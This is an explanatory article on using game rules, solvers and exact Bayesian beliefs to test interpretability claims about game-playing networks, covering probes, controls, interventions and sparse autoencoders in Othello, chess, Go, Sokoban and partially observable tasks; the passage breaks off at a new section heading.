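# Using game rules, solvers and known optimal play to check interpretability claims about game-playing agents

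## Games, agents and the tests applied to their networks

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network's internal numbers represent and how they combine into an output. Many of its claims are hard to check. If a researcher reports that a language model has an internal representation of honesty, there is no list of correct answers to compare the report with. Claims about game-playing networks are easier to check because a short program can determine where every piece stands and which moves are legal, and for some games a longer program can compute the best move.

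In the puzzle Sokoban, an agent walks around a small walled grid and has to push every box onto a target square. It can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) fitted a small classifier, called a probe, to the internal activations of a network that plays Sokoban. For each square, the probe predicts which way the next box to leave it will go (up, down, left or right), or that no box will leave it again. If the probe outputs "left" for a square with a box on it, what could show that this prediction is right?

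We can check a probe's prediction that the box will go left by letting the game run. Even if the prediction is correct, the probe may have worked out the obvious push from the positions of the box and the target, without any contribution from the network. Or the network may hold the information but never use it. Whether left is a *good* push is a separate question, which can be answered by a program that solves the level but not by the agent's own play.

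### The games

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. The first player to connect their two opposite edges with an unbroken chain wins. Pieces never move or leave the board, and no game can end in a tie.

In a gridworld, an agent moves one square at a time across a board where walls block some squares. The designer sets which squares give a reward, such as the exit of a maze, so anyone can compute the shortest route.

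Othello uses an 8×8 board, and every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's own. The trapped discs then turn over to the mover's colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. In chess, the aim is to attack the enemy king so that it cannot escape. In Go, the players place stones to surround territory, and a group of stones that the opponent encloses completely comes off the board.

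### Policies, values and training

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, by combining the previous layer's numbers using multipliers called weights, which are learned in training and then fixed. A policy network maps a position to a probability for each possible move. A value estimate is a single number for how well play is expected to go from a position, measured as the expected result in chess and the expected future reward in Sokoban.

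One network can compute both. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi at superhuman strength, works this way, and McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, write it as

(**p**, v) = f_θ(z⁰)

where z⁰ is the encoded position, θ the weights, **p** the move probabilities and v the expected outcome. The weights start out random. The program then plays against itself, and before each move it runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. Search makes the play slightly better than the raw network would manage. Training pulls **p** towards the moves that came out of the search and v towards the results of the games, the improved network generates better games, and the cycle repeats. No human game enters at any point.

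Sokoban has no opponent, so the agent learns from a reward that the designer attaches to progress on the puzzle. Bush and colleagues studied a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent. Its memory has the same grid layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, and it runs three rounds of internal computation before every move. The agent is model-free, meaning it was given no simulator of the game and no search procedure. This makes a claim to have found plans inside it both interesting and in need of checking.

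Games are also practical for this work because they are easy to simulate and can sometimes be solved exactly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, generated 20 million random legal Othello games to train a single network. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, describes the classical recipe for game programs as a search function, which looks ahead, and an evaluation function, which scores board positions numerically. Minimax search tries every move, then every reply, and assumes that each side picks what is best for itself. If the search reaches the end of the game on every line that matters, the result is a proof, and the program is a solver. If it has to stop early and score unfinished positions, the result is an estimate, and the program is an engine, however strong it is. Hex has been solved on small boards, and a general proof shows that the first player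 wins with perfect play.

### Probes, interventions and circuits

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property of a position from a network's activations. Write *h* for the activations, a list of *d* numbers. For each class *k* that the property can take, a linear probe has its own list of *d* weights, *w_k*, and computes a score called a logit:

logit_k = w_k · h

The probe computes a logit for each class by multiplying *h* and that class's weights entry by entry and adding up the products (many probes also add a constant). It predicts the class with the highest logit. To fit the probe, researchers record *h* for many positions, label each with the correct answer, and adjust the weights until the predictions match the labels. They then score the probe on positions not used in the fitting. In the Sokoban case, *h* is the 32 numbers for one square, so five classes need 160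 weights.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Small probes are preferable because a large one can do the computation itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal model the researcher chooses.

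An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see whether behaviour changes as a claim predicts. The simplest kind reuses the probe's weights:

h → h + γ w_k

Here γ is a strength that the researcher picks. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks that learn several variants of Othello, applies this formula at every layer with γ = 5. Adding a chosen vector to push behaviour in a predicted direction is called steering. The edit raises the probe's own logit for class *k* by γ‖w_k‖² regardless of how the network uses the edited activations, so a changed probe reading on those activations is not evidence that the network uses what the probe found. That evidence has to come from the resulting behaviour, such as whether the box now travels the other way or whether the network now predicts the moves that are legal on the altered board.

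Researchers can also take information out. Amnesic probing deletes the part of *h* that lies along a probe's direction *w*:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

After this, w·h̃ = 0, so the probe can no longer extract the information. If play then gets worse in the relevant respect, either the deleted information mattered or the deletion also damaged something else. Unchanged play is only weak evidence that the information didn't matter because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

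In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on a position that has the property and on another that lacks it, copies part of the activations from one run into the other, and measures how far the output shifts. This needs no vector from a probe, but the experimenter still has to choose which layer to copy, which part of it, and what to measure. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess reasoning, notes that these choices can change the conclusion for the same model and dataset, so it applies six different interventions of increasing severity.

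It is hard to choose which part of a layer to edit, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is one attempt to find better units. It is a second network that learns to represent the activations using a few active "features" from a large set, from which the original numbers can be rebuilt. It needs no labels, so someone still has to work out what each feature stands for. Features can also be steered. When *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) scaled features by factors between −2 and 2, the network's move output responded almost linearly, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96.

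A network's weights stay fixed while its activations change with every position. A circuit is a set of a network's components, with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. A claim about a circuit in the weights is a claim about how the activations get their values. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) make such a claim about a Sokoban agent in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They claim that particular small blocks of weights lengthen a stretch of planned path. This is more ambitious than claiming that the plan can be read from the activations, and it can be shown wrong in more ways, because anyone can inspect the weights and change them.

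### What a high probe score leaves open

High accuracy is weak evidence for the Sokoban probe, because most squares of most levels never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always answered "never" would also be right on nearly every square. Bush and colleagues therefore report macro F1, which scores each class separately, balancing false alarms against misses, and then averages the scores so that rare classes count as much as the common one. Macro F1 corrects for this imbalance but does not explain where the probe's score comes from.

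In chess, Hex or Sokoban, the network receives the whole board as input, so the input already contains, in principle, everything the rules determine about the position. McGrath and colleagues make this point using information theory, noting that a network can lose information about its input but never add any. Information can be present without being accessible, as in an encrypted photograph, which contains everything in the original though nobody can see the picture. A probe therefore measures how *accessible* a property is at some layer, and accessibility is meaningful only by comparison.

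The most direct control for a probe on a network's activations is a probe on the raw input. AlphaZero's input has a separate 8×8 grid of zeros and ones for each type of piece, so a probe for "the side to move has a rook on e4" would score perfectly before the network had computed anything. Only accuracy above the raw-input probe's counts as evidence of the network's own computation. McGrath and colleagues and Bush and colleagues both run this control.

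Another comparison uses a copy of the network with random weights, since even random layers combine the input in many new ways, some of them useful to a probe. In the Othello study by Li and colleagues, the network's input is only the sequence of moves, and the probe predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" gives an error of about 47%. Small nonlinear probes on the untrained network reduced this to about 26%, an improvement that might have been credited to training without this control. On the trained network, the best layer gave an error of 1.7%.

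In the same study, linear probes had error rates of at least 20% on the trained network, compared with 27% to 29% on the random one. These results did not show that the trained network lacked a representation of the board. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its summary of the probing literature that a failed probe is weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the location probed.

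Shuffled labels are the standard guard against a probe that memorises. Hewitt and Liang, who introduced the idea for language models in 2019, gave each word type a random label, fitted a second probe to these meaningless labels, and defined selectivity as the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Giving each word a random label works as a control because the same words recur in the test data, where a probe that has memorised their labels will score well. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing, notes that it is less clear how to apply this control to other kinds of property. Most board positions, for example, never recur. If each position had a random label, any probe would score at chance on new positions, and the control would be trivially easy to beat.

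*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) checks probes on Hex with a control that keeps the labels but scrambles the board, moving each cell to another position by one fixed rule. The scrambled boards contain the same information but lose the shapes that matter in Hex, so a probe that does almost as well on them has picked up something other than Hex. This happened with two patterns called ladders, which were easy to detect and so had low selectivity, perhaps because they sit along the edge of the board and can occur in fewer places.

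None of these controls shows that the network *uses* what the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help with the task, yet a probe could still learn to read it from the trained model. Activations can therefore contain information that the network does not use. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation and not causation "in any forms". Lovering and colleagues add behavioural tests, using boards on which the agent wins only if it plays the moves that a concept calls for, but they acknowledge that passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. Showing that the network uses encoded information takes an intervention, and interventions need their own controls. The usual control is a random vector of about the same length as the probe's, since a large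 enough change in any direction may disturb play.

### Sources of ground truth

An answer counts as ground truth when something other than the network under study fixes it. Games offer several sources of answers, and they differ in authority. From the firmest to the softest:

- The rules, written as a program, settle the true state of the board, the legal moves and the result of a finished game, but not which legal move is good.
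- Exhaustive solution, by a solver or by a tablebase (a stored table of exact results for every position with few pieces left), settles the value of a position and the full set of best moves, but only where the game is small enough to search to the end.
- Search by a strong engine gives a good estimate of the best move in positions that nobody has solved, but cannot prove it, and a deeper search may overturn it.
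- The agent's own later behaviour settles whether a forecast of its actions came true, but not whether those actions were sound or what inside the network caused them.
- Human judgement can supply labels for strategic ideas that no program defines, but cannot settle a case on which strong players disagree.

This order applies to facts about the game and can be wrong for claims about the agent. A solver can prove that pushing the box left is the only way to finish the level, and the agent may still push it right. The claim "the agent will push this box left" should therefore be checked against the agent's behaviour, and a probe that agreed with the solver instead would be a bad probe of the agent. Behaviour does not strictly meet the definition of ground truth, since the network itself produces it, but it is still independent of the probe, as a test of a forecast requires.

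The labels in the Sokoban study come from the agent's behaviour and can be assigned only after the episode ends, when it is certain which way each box went. If the agent intended to push a box left but later changed its plan and pushed it right, the label is "right", and a probe that correctly read the original intention is scored as wrong. Some of the probe's apparent errors may therefore be correct readings of abandoned plans, and the score alone cannot distinguish these from real mistakes.

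McGrath and colleagues took many of their chess concepts from the component scores inside the engine Stockfish 8, such as its scores for king safety and mobility. These quantities are not in the rules of chess; they come from formulas written by people. The scores are exactly reproducible, and a probe can match them closely, but even a perfect match would show only agreement with those formulas, not that the formulas evaluate the position correctly.

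## Labels computed from the rules of the game

A short program can turn a list of Othello moves into the exact board. It starts from the opening position, which has white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4, and black moves first. If black plays d3, the program searches outward from d3 in all eight directions for a run of white discs with a black disc at the far end. It finds d4, with d5 behind it, and turns d4 black, which leaves four black discs and one white. To list white's legal moves, it runs the same search from every empty square with the colours swapped, and finds c3, c5 and e3.

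In general, if B₀ is the opening position and m_t is move number t, the program computes

B_t = update(B_{t−1}, m_t), y_t = g(B_t)

where g picks out whatever property the researcher wants as a label. It can return the contents of one square, whether a given move is legal, or whether the last move flipped a particular disc. In chess it can return the squares that a rook attacks, and in Go the liberties of a group of stones, which are the empty points directly next to it. The researcher pairs y_t with the network's activations h_t after move t. An Othello probe has 64 × 3 = 192 outputs, because each square is empty or holds one of two kinds of disc. A chess probe has 64 × 13, for six piece types in two colours plus "empty".

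These labels contain no errors and cost almost nothing to produce. The difficulty is in choosing g.

### A probe that failed because of its labels

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Each move is input as a token for one of the 60 squares a player can move to. The input doesn't indicate that c3 is next to d4, or even that there is a board, so the network, unlike AlphaZero, has to infer the board from the moves. Because the training games were random, it could learn which moves are legal but not which are good.

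*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe could read the board when the labels "black" and "white" were replaced with "mine" and "theirs", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. In the example above, after black plays d3 it is white's turn, so e5 is "mine" and the four black discs are "theirs". The earlier result, in which nonlinear probes recovered the board and linear probes did badly, therefore doesn't show that the network stores the board nonlinearly.

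A little algebra shows why the choice matters so much. For an occupied square, let s = +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. Let p = +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

c = s · p

If the activations hold s and p along separate directions, a linear probe can read s directly. It can't read c, because that requires multiplying s and p, so it classifies at most three of their four combinations correctly. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, which is why the original labels worked for nonlinear probes but not for linear ones. It also makes sense that training would favour s. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that the rule for a legal move depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. The same computation therefore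 works for both players.

With the new labels, their linear probes were 90.8% accurate at the first layer of an eight-layer network and 99.5% accurate at the last three. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a replication on a smaller 6×6 board, compared the two labellings. Its linear probes were 98.0% accurate with mine/theirs labels and 75.5% accurate with black/white labels.

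Both labellings describe the board correctly, and the rules can't show which one a network's activations follow. So a linear probe may fail only because the researcher labelled the right fact in the wrong form. But a researcher who tries enough labellings may eventually find one that fits by luck. Scoring the probe on unseen games reduces that risk somewhat, and interventions reduce it more.

### How complete the internal board is

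The Othello papers of 2022 and 2023 showed that the board can be read from the network's activations. Later work mostly concerns how much of the network's behaviour that board explains. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the common account from several earlier papers, in which the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues supported the updating step by training another linear probe, which identifies the discs that the current move flips.

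In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that the models learned very similar board features. Accuracy was up to 99% on a test that matches internal features to the board without supervision. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for an internal representation of the board than the original experiments.

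The rules also allow a test that needs no probe. Different move orders can lead to the same position, and a rules program can find these cases. If a network's activations represent the position and not just the history, two such move orders should produce similar activations. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran this test on a network they had trained on chess move lists. They took 200,000 move sequences and grouped those that ended in the same position. At every layer, activations within a group were more alike than activations in general. The gap was between half and one standard deviation in early layers and more than five in some of the last layers. So the late layers depend heavily on the position, though they may still carry traces of the move order.

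There is also evidence that the network's representation of the board is less tidy than a 99% probe score suggests. In the 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04 and colleagues argued that the network combines many local rules of thumb and has no single clean procedure for tracking the board. A probe score can't settle this, because enough partial rules would also give the right board nearly every time. Single neurons provide better evidence. Singh and colleagues fitted decision trees, which are short chains of yes/no questions about the game state, to the activations of individual neurons. According to Zhang's summary, trees at most four questions deep described nearly half the neurons in layer 5 fairly well (R² above 0.7).

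If the rules of thumb have gaps, an opponent who looks for them should be able to find them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested this on 24 chess networks, which they trained on six sets of games with four training objectives each. The networks trained on the largest sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. Balogh and Jelasity then had the networks play against a program that always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against most networks, this forced an illegal move in nearly every game. One of the most robust networks, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move in just under 40% of games. This rose to 86% when each game began with 60 random legal moves, which led to positions unlike those people usually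 reach.

Some of these failures look like failures of the internal board itself. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many of the networks suddenly became extremely unreliable beyond that length. We wouldn't expect this from a network that computed legality from an internal board, because the legal moves in a position don't depend on how long the game has lasted.

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the board decoded by a linear probe is related to the network's errors. They chose moves that made the decoded board as wrong as possible. This was a weak attack, sometimes weaker than letting the network choose the moves for both sides. When it did produce an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the decoded board too. For the standard network trained on 16 million human games, only 19% of such moves would have been legal on the decoded board. They conclude that the decoded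 board has no causal role in most of the networks.

That conclusion may be too strong, because their probes read only the last layer, where a network has mostly computed its move and may no longer need the board. In Davis and colleagues' 12-layer chess network, board probes were most accurate around layers seven and eight, and in Zhang's Othello network they became slightly worse at the final layer. The illegal moves still show, without any probe, that none of the 24 networks learned the rules completely.

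### Scoring an edit with the rules

An intervention on an internal board needs a correct answer to compare with the network's new output, and the rules provide one. The researcher changes the activations so that, according to the probe, a piece has vanished or moved. The rules program makes the same change to the real board and lists the moves that are now legal. If the network's predictions depend on its internal board, they should shift to the new list. (Changing the position that the network receives as input is a different experiment.)

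Li and colleagues edited the Othello board this way using their nonlinear probes. Nanda and colleagues did it by adding vectors, which became possible once the probe was linear. Davis and colleagues brought the method to chess on a large scale. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million online games, in which each move is a pair of tokens for the starting and destination squares. Its moves were legal 99.9% of the time. They then carried out nearly 500,000 interventions as follows:

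1. Run the network on part of a game and note the square *s* to which it gives the highest probability, and the piece *z* on that square.
2. Subtract the linear probe's vector for "*z* on *s*" from the activations, scaled to half the length of the normalised activations.
3. Remove *z* from the real board, which gives the target board B′.
4. Add up the probability that the edited network gives to tokens that belong to a legal move on B′.

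They call the result legal move probability mass:

P(y | B′) = Σ y_v, summed over tokens v that are legal on B′

where y_v is the probability of token v. The table gives the averages.

| Change to the activations | Board used for scoring | Mean probability on legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | original board | 99.7% |
| None | target board, piece removed | 41.0% |
| Linear-probe vector | target board, piece removed | 88.8% |
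| Vectors from a sparse autoencoder | target board, piece removed | about 41% |
| Activations from six tokens later | board six tokens later | 62.0% |

In their abstract, Davis and colleagues report success rates of 88% for linear probes and 41% for sparse autoencoders. Both figures are average probabilities, not the share of edits that worked, and an unedited network also scores 41% on the target board. The unedited network puts roughly 60% of its probability on its top move, which becomes illegal when the piece is removed, and most of the rest on moves that are still legal. The sparse-autoencoder edits did only slightly better than no edit. The difference was statistically significant because the samples were so large, but it was too small to matter.

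The controls support the linear-probe result. A random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the probe's vector did so only 0.05% of the time. So the effect came from the direction of the edit, not its size.

The score has a weakness, however, because removing a piece mostly shortens the list of legal moves. An edit that only discouraged the network from choosing square *s* could therefore score well without changing any representation of the board. Moves that become legal only after the edit are a stricter test, as are edits that rearrange several pieces. Davis and colleagues give an example of a rearrangement after 1. e4 d5, where the network put 75.8% of its probability on capturing the d5 pawn with the e4 pawn. They added the probe vectors for black pawns on d7 and e5 and subtracted those for d5 and e7. On the edited board, the e4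 pawn is blocked and has nothing to capture. The network then put 76% on moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing on moving the e4 pawn. This is a single position, but the result is hard to explain as suppression of one square, since the blocking pawn on e5 wasn't there before.

### Board state as a test for sparse autoencoders

Board games provide an obvious list of features that a sparse autoencoder ought to find, such as a knight on f3 or an empty square on a5, whereas nobody can say in advance which features it ought to find in a language model. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses such lists to compare sparse autoencoders trained on chess and Othello networks. One of its measures, coverage, finds the single feature that best detects each board fact and averages those detection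 scores. The other, board reconstruction, rebuilds the whole board from features that reliably indicate particular facts. Davis and colleagues report that the autoencoders captured some of the board but did worse than linear probes at reconstructing it.

Davis and colleagues' own autoencoders had the same problem. Probes trained on the autoencoder features classified the board no better than a linear probe on the third layer of the original network, and usually did worse than a probe on the network's input embeddings alone. Davis and colleagues suggest that the training objective causes this by favouring the merging of unrelated facts about pieces and squares whenever it lowers reconstruction error.

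Zhang obtained better results on 6×6 Othello, with a much smaller network and a different way of scoring. The thesis describes every position with about 700 yes/no facts computed from the rules, such as "the opponent has a disc on square 8" or "square 27 has not been played", and fits a decision tree that predicts from those facts when each feature is active. A feature counts as highly interpretable if the tree's F1 score exceeds 0.99. The share of the autoencoder's features that passed fell from 35.8% in the first layer to 6.8% in the last. Gaps in the list of facts may explain part of this decline. For a fifth of the autoencoder's features, neither a single tree nor a combination of 100 trees could reach even 0.9, which Zhang attributes to the 700 facts lacking the concept that those features track. As with the failed black-and-white probe, a low score may therefore mean only that the labels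 leave out the right concept.

Zhang also applies the stricter test to edits. Setting ten features for an opponent's disc on square 20 to zero raised the total probability of the moves legal only on the altered board from 20.0% to 34.1%, while changing an unrelated feature gave 20.4%. So editing features from a sparse autoencoder can sometimes change a network's representation of the board, although the chess results alone would suggest otherwise. But Zhang chose the features by hand and ran all the experiments on one 32-move game, whereas Davis and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of positions with an automatic procedure.

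### Ladders in Go

The board position is the simplest fact that the rules determine. A harder one is whether a ladder in Go captures a group. When a group of stones has one liberty left, the opponent can capture it on the next move. In a ladder, the attacker keeps reducing a group to one liberty and the defender keeps extending it to get a second, so the stones form a diagonal staircase across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the group. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies on the path, the group connects to it and escapes. Because the moves are almost entirely forced, a program can play a ladder out and return "captured" or "escaped".

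Beginners learn ladders quickly, but Go networks handle them poorly, and many Go programs, from AlphaGo to KataGo, compute ladder outcomes with separate code and give them to the network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) uses these outcomes as probe labels. The researchers collected 1,655,000 ladders from online games, half of them escapes, froze the network, and trained a small added output to predict whether the defender escapes. They relate their results to earlier evidence from ELF OpenGo that AlphaZero-type networks don't fully recognise ladders.

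Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, looked for where Leela Zero makes the judgement. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, with 40 layers of 256 channels, each a 19×19 grid of numbers. Its input includes no ladder information. Du generated 50 pairs of boards, with the same ladder on both boards in a pair and a breaker on only one. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder an average log probability of −0.925 without the breaker (about 40%) and −3.375 with it (about 3%).

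Du then patched activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the board without it, and measured

effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

with every term a log probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network treated the board as if the breaker were there. Patching channel 118 alone, in the first five layers, had an effect of 79.9%. This lowers the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to just under 6%, by changing 1,805 numbers. The next best channel had an effect of 15.7%. Information in Leela Zero can spread at most two points per layer in each direction, so on Du's example board the breaker could not influence the ladder move before about the fourth layer. The signal in channel 118 appears about as early as it possibly could.

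Du also moved one black stone so that the ladder disappeared. The network's choice of moves changed completely, but channel 118 looked nearly the same. The channel therefore signals something like "a stone here would break a ladder" rather than "this ladder fails", and Leela Zero must recognise the ladder itself somewhere else. A probe trained only on boards with ladders, labelled "captured" or "escaped", could not have distinguished these two interpretations. The result covers only ladders running from the upper right to the lower left, with two starting lengths, although follow-up work found similar channels for the other directions.

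Liberties may have the same labelling problem. A program can count them exactly, but a strong Go player who commented on Du's post expects networks to track something closer to "fighting liberties", the number of moves a capture would take in realistic play. The rules give no formula for that number.

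## True states that the agent cannot see

In chess, Go and Othello, the input contains enough information to work out the whole position, but in poker the other players' cards are hidden. The simulator, the program that runs the game, still stores every card, so a researcher can label each position with the cards the agent can't see and train a probe to predict them from the agent's activations. The same method works for an agent in a half-explored house, or for one whose partner has a private goal.

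Even a perfect player can't know a face-down card. It can only work out how likely each card is, given everything it has seen so far. A researcher can therefore probe for the true hidden state, which the simulator records, or for the belief, which is the probability an ideal observer would assign to each possible hidden state given the agent's observations.

### Computing the exact belief

Suppose that b(s) is the current probability of hidden state s, and that the agent takes action a and then observes o. The simulator's code supplies T(s'|s,a), the probability that the action turns state s into s', and O(o|s'), the probability of observing o in state s'. The new belief is

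b'(s') ∝ O(o|s') Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum updates the old belief to account for any change in the world, and multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. The sign ∝ means that we divide the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

For example, a guard is in room A or room B while the agent listens outside. Each turn, the guard changes rooms with probability 0.1. The agent then hears a noise, which comes from the guard's room with probability 0.8 and from the other room with probability 0.2. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each room and hears two noises from A.

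1. Carrying the belief forward leaves 0.5 for each room. Multiplying by O gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for B, and dividing by their total gives 0.8 and 0.2.
2. Carrying this forward gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B. Multiplying by O gives 0.592 and 0.052, and dividing by 0.644 gives 0.919 and 0.081.

If the second noise had come from B instead, the belief would be 0.416 for A and 0.584 for B.

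It makes sense to look for such beliefs inside an agent because the best achievable reward depends on the agent's history only through the belief. An agent that stored the belief could forget everything else. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether training leads networks towards storing the belief. They trained networks with a memory on small environments and measured the mutual information between the memory and the belief, which is how much one reveals about the other. It rose during training, and agents with higher mutual information earned more reward. It fell for hidden variables that did not affect the best action. A probe may therefore fail on an irrelevant variable because the network has discarded it.

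The form of the label matters here too, as it did for black and white discs in Othello. If the guard never moved, each noise from A would multiply the odds on A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which adds log 4 to the log-odds. The log-odds would then be a running sum, which a linear memory can hold exactly. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for worlds whose hidden state changes deterministically. The result is for a hand-constructed memory, so it shows that a network could store this information, but not that training would lead it to do so.

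### Correct beliefs that miss the truth

After two noises from A, the guard is still in room B about 8% of the time. In those cases a probe that read the ideal belief perfectly would predict A, and the simulator's label would count it as wrong. The highest average accuracy that any probe can reach on the true state is the average of the largest probability in the belief:

ceiling = E[max_s b(s)]

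After one noise, the best expected accuracy for a probe is 80%. A much higher score on a large test set would suggest that hidden information had leaked into the agent's input.

In this example, the ceiling is still 80% after two noises, because the best guess is always the room that the latest noise came from. A network that stored only the latest noise would therefore score as well as one that combined both, but its probabilities would be different. The exact belief gives the room with the latest noise a probability of 0.919 when the noises agree and 0.584 when they disagree, while the latest noise alone justifies 0.8 in both cases. To find out whether a network combines evidence, a researcher has to compare the probe's probabilities with the exact belief as well as checking its top guess.

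*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the belief is especially simple. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, which disagree about every shape. Each rule has probability 0.5 before the first move, and the response to that move reveals which one applies, so an ideal agent averages half an error per board. One feature of the sparse autoencoder is active when the agent opens an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, and these moves succeed about half the time. Before the agent sees the response, a probe for the true rule should score at chance. The evidence that the agent switches rules after a rejection comes from a few example episodes, but the feature fits the expected strategy.

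### Maps decoded from memory

The exact belief is often too hard to compute. For an agent walking through an unfamiliar house, computing it would require a probability for every possible floor plan. But the simulator has the true floor plan, which Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used as their label in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. Their agents sensed only their own movement and the coordinates of a goal, yet they reached the goal in about 95% of trials in simulated copies of real houses that they had not encountered in training.

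A linear probe on the agents' memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when a step moved them less than expected. An agent with ideal beliefs would therefore be nearly certain whether it had collided, so a high score is reasonable. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw the free floor space near the agent's path. They scored each drawn map by dividing the area it shared with the true map by the total area that either covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path.

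It's hard to say whether 32.5% is good, since nobody knows what an ideal observer would score. The decoder's output may also include information that isn't in the agent's memory. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The decoder had learned from many houses that walls come in such pairs, so it could have added the second wall itself.

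A memory transplant avoids this problem because it involves no map decoder. Wijmans and colleagues trained a second agent to repeat a trip using the memory of an agent that had finished it. Path efficiency, which compares the route taken with the shortest one, rose from 62.9% for the first agent to 85.0% for the second. Second agents given an empty memory or one from an untrained network scored 13 points lower than those given the real memory. The memory therefore contained spatial information that an agent could use, but it was incomplete, since decoders recovered positions from detours poorly. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents that could see.

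Training can also directly teach an agent to store the quantity that is later decoded. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, decoded past and future positions from the memory of an agent that sees only a small window of a 96×96 world. An added training objective required the agent to track its current position, so finding positions in its memory is less surprising than finding maps in the blind agents' memory.

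### A partner's intention

If the environment assigns a partner's private goal, researchers know the true value of a state that the agent cannot see. The 2026 write-up *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes two agents on a 9×7 grid, each with a private goal at the end of one of three corridors. The agents collide if they enter a bottleneck together, so each benefits from predicting the other's route. A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted the partner's corridor with a macro F1 that rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance for three corridors, to 0.903 by step five.

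The rise fits an agent that gathers evidence, but it may have a simpler explanation. By step five the partner may already be close to its corridor, so a probe on the partner's visible position might do nearly as well. The write-up compares the original probe only with chance. The starting score may also be too low. If the two goals always differ, as the description suggests, the agent's own goal rules out one corridor, so an ideal observer would be right half the time before anyone moved.

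Adding the probe's vector to the agent's memory slightly changed its next move but not its eventual route. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random one. The write-up's explanation is that the direction that best predicts a partner's goal need not be the one the policy uses. The design also has a confound, which the write-up acknowledges. Both agents run the same network, so what looks like an inference about the partner could be a by-product of the shared weights. The write-up proposes separate networks for the next experiment.

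Intention labels are less objective when the environment doesn't assign a goal. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines a fixed list of intentions, such as "pick up an onion from the onion pile", and takes the labels from the environment, but someone has to choose the list. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that neither an opponent's next action nor a future state of the environment represents intent well in every task.

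### Hidden cards and language models

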